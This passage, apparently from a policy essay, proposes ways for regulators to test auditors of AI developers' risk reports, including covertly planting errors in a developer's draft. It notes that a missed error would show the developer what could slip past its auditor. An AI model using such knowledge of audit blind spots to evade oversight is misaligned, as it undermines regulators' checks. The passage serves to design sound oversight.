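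Skilled people would need months to write a convincing report and its records, and the material would stop being useful once the answers leaked. Testing auditors this way would still use experts' time more efficiently than inspecting every audit, because 20 teams could take the same test. Developers could reduce the work by donating old risk reports and records, with the sensitive parts removed. They shouldn't choose the flaws, since they might avoid the kinds they are most likely to make themselves.

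A regulator could test auditors without their knowledge by agreeing with a developer to plant an error in the draft the developer sends to its usual auditor. The regulator would keep a sealed description of the error, and the developer would have to correct it before publication. This would be the most realistic version of the test, but if the auditor missed the error, the developer would learn exactly what it could get past that auditor. The regulator should therefore use the method rarely and reassign the audit afterward.
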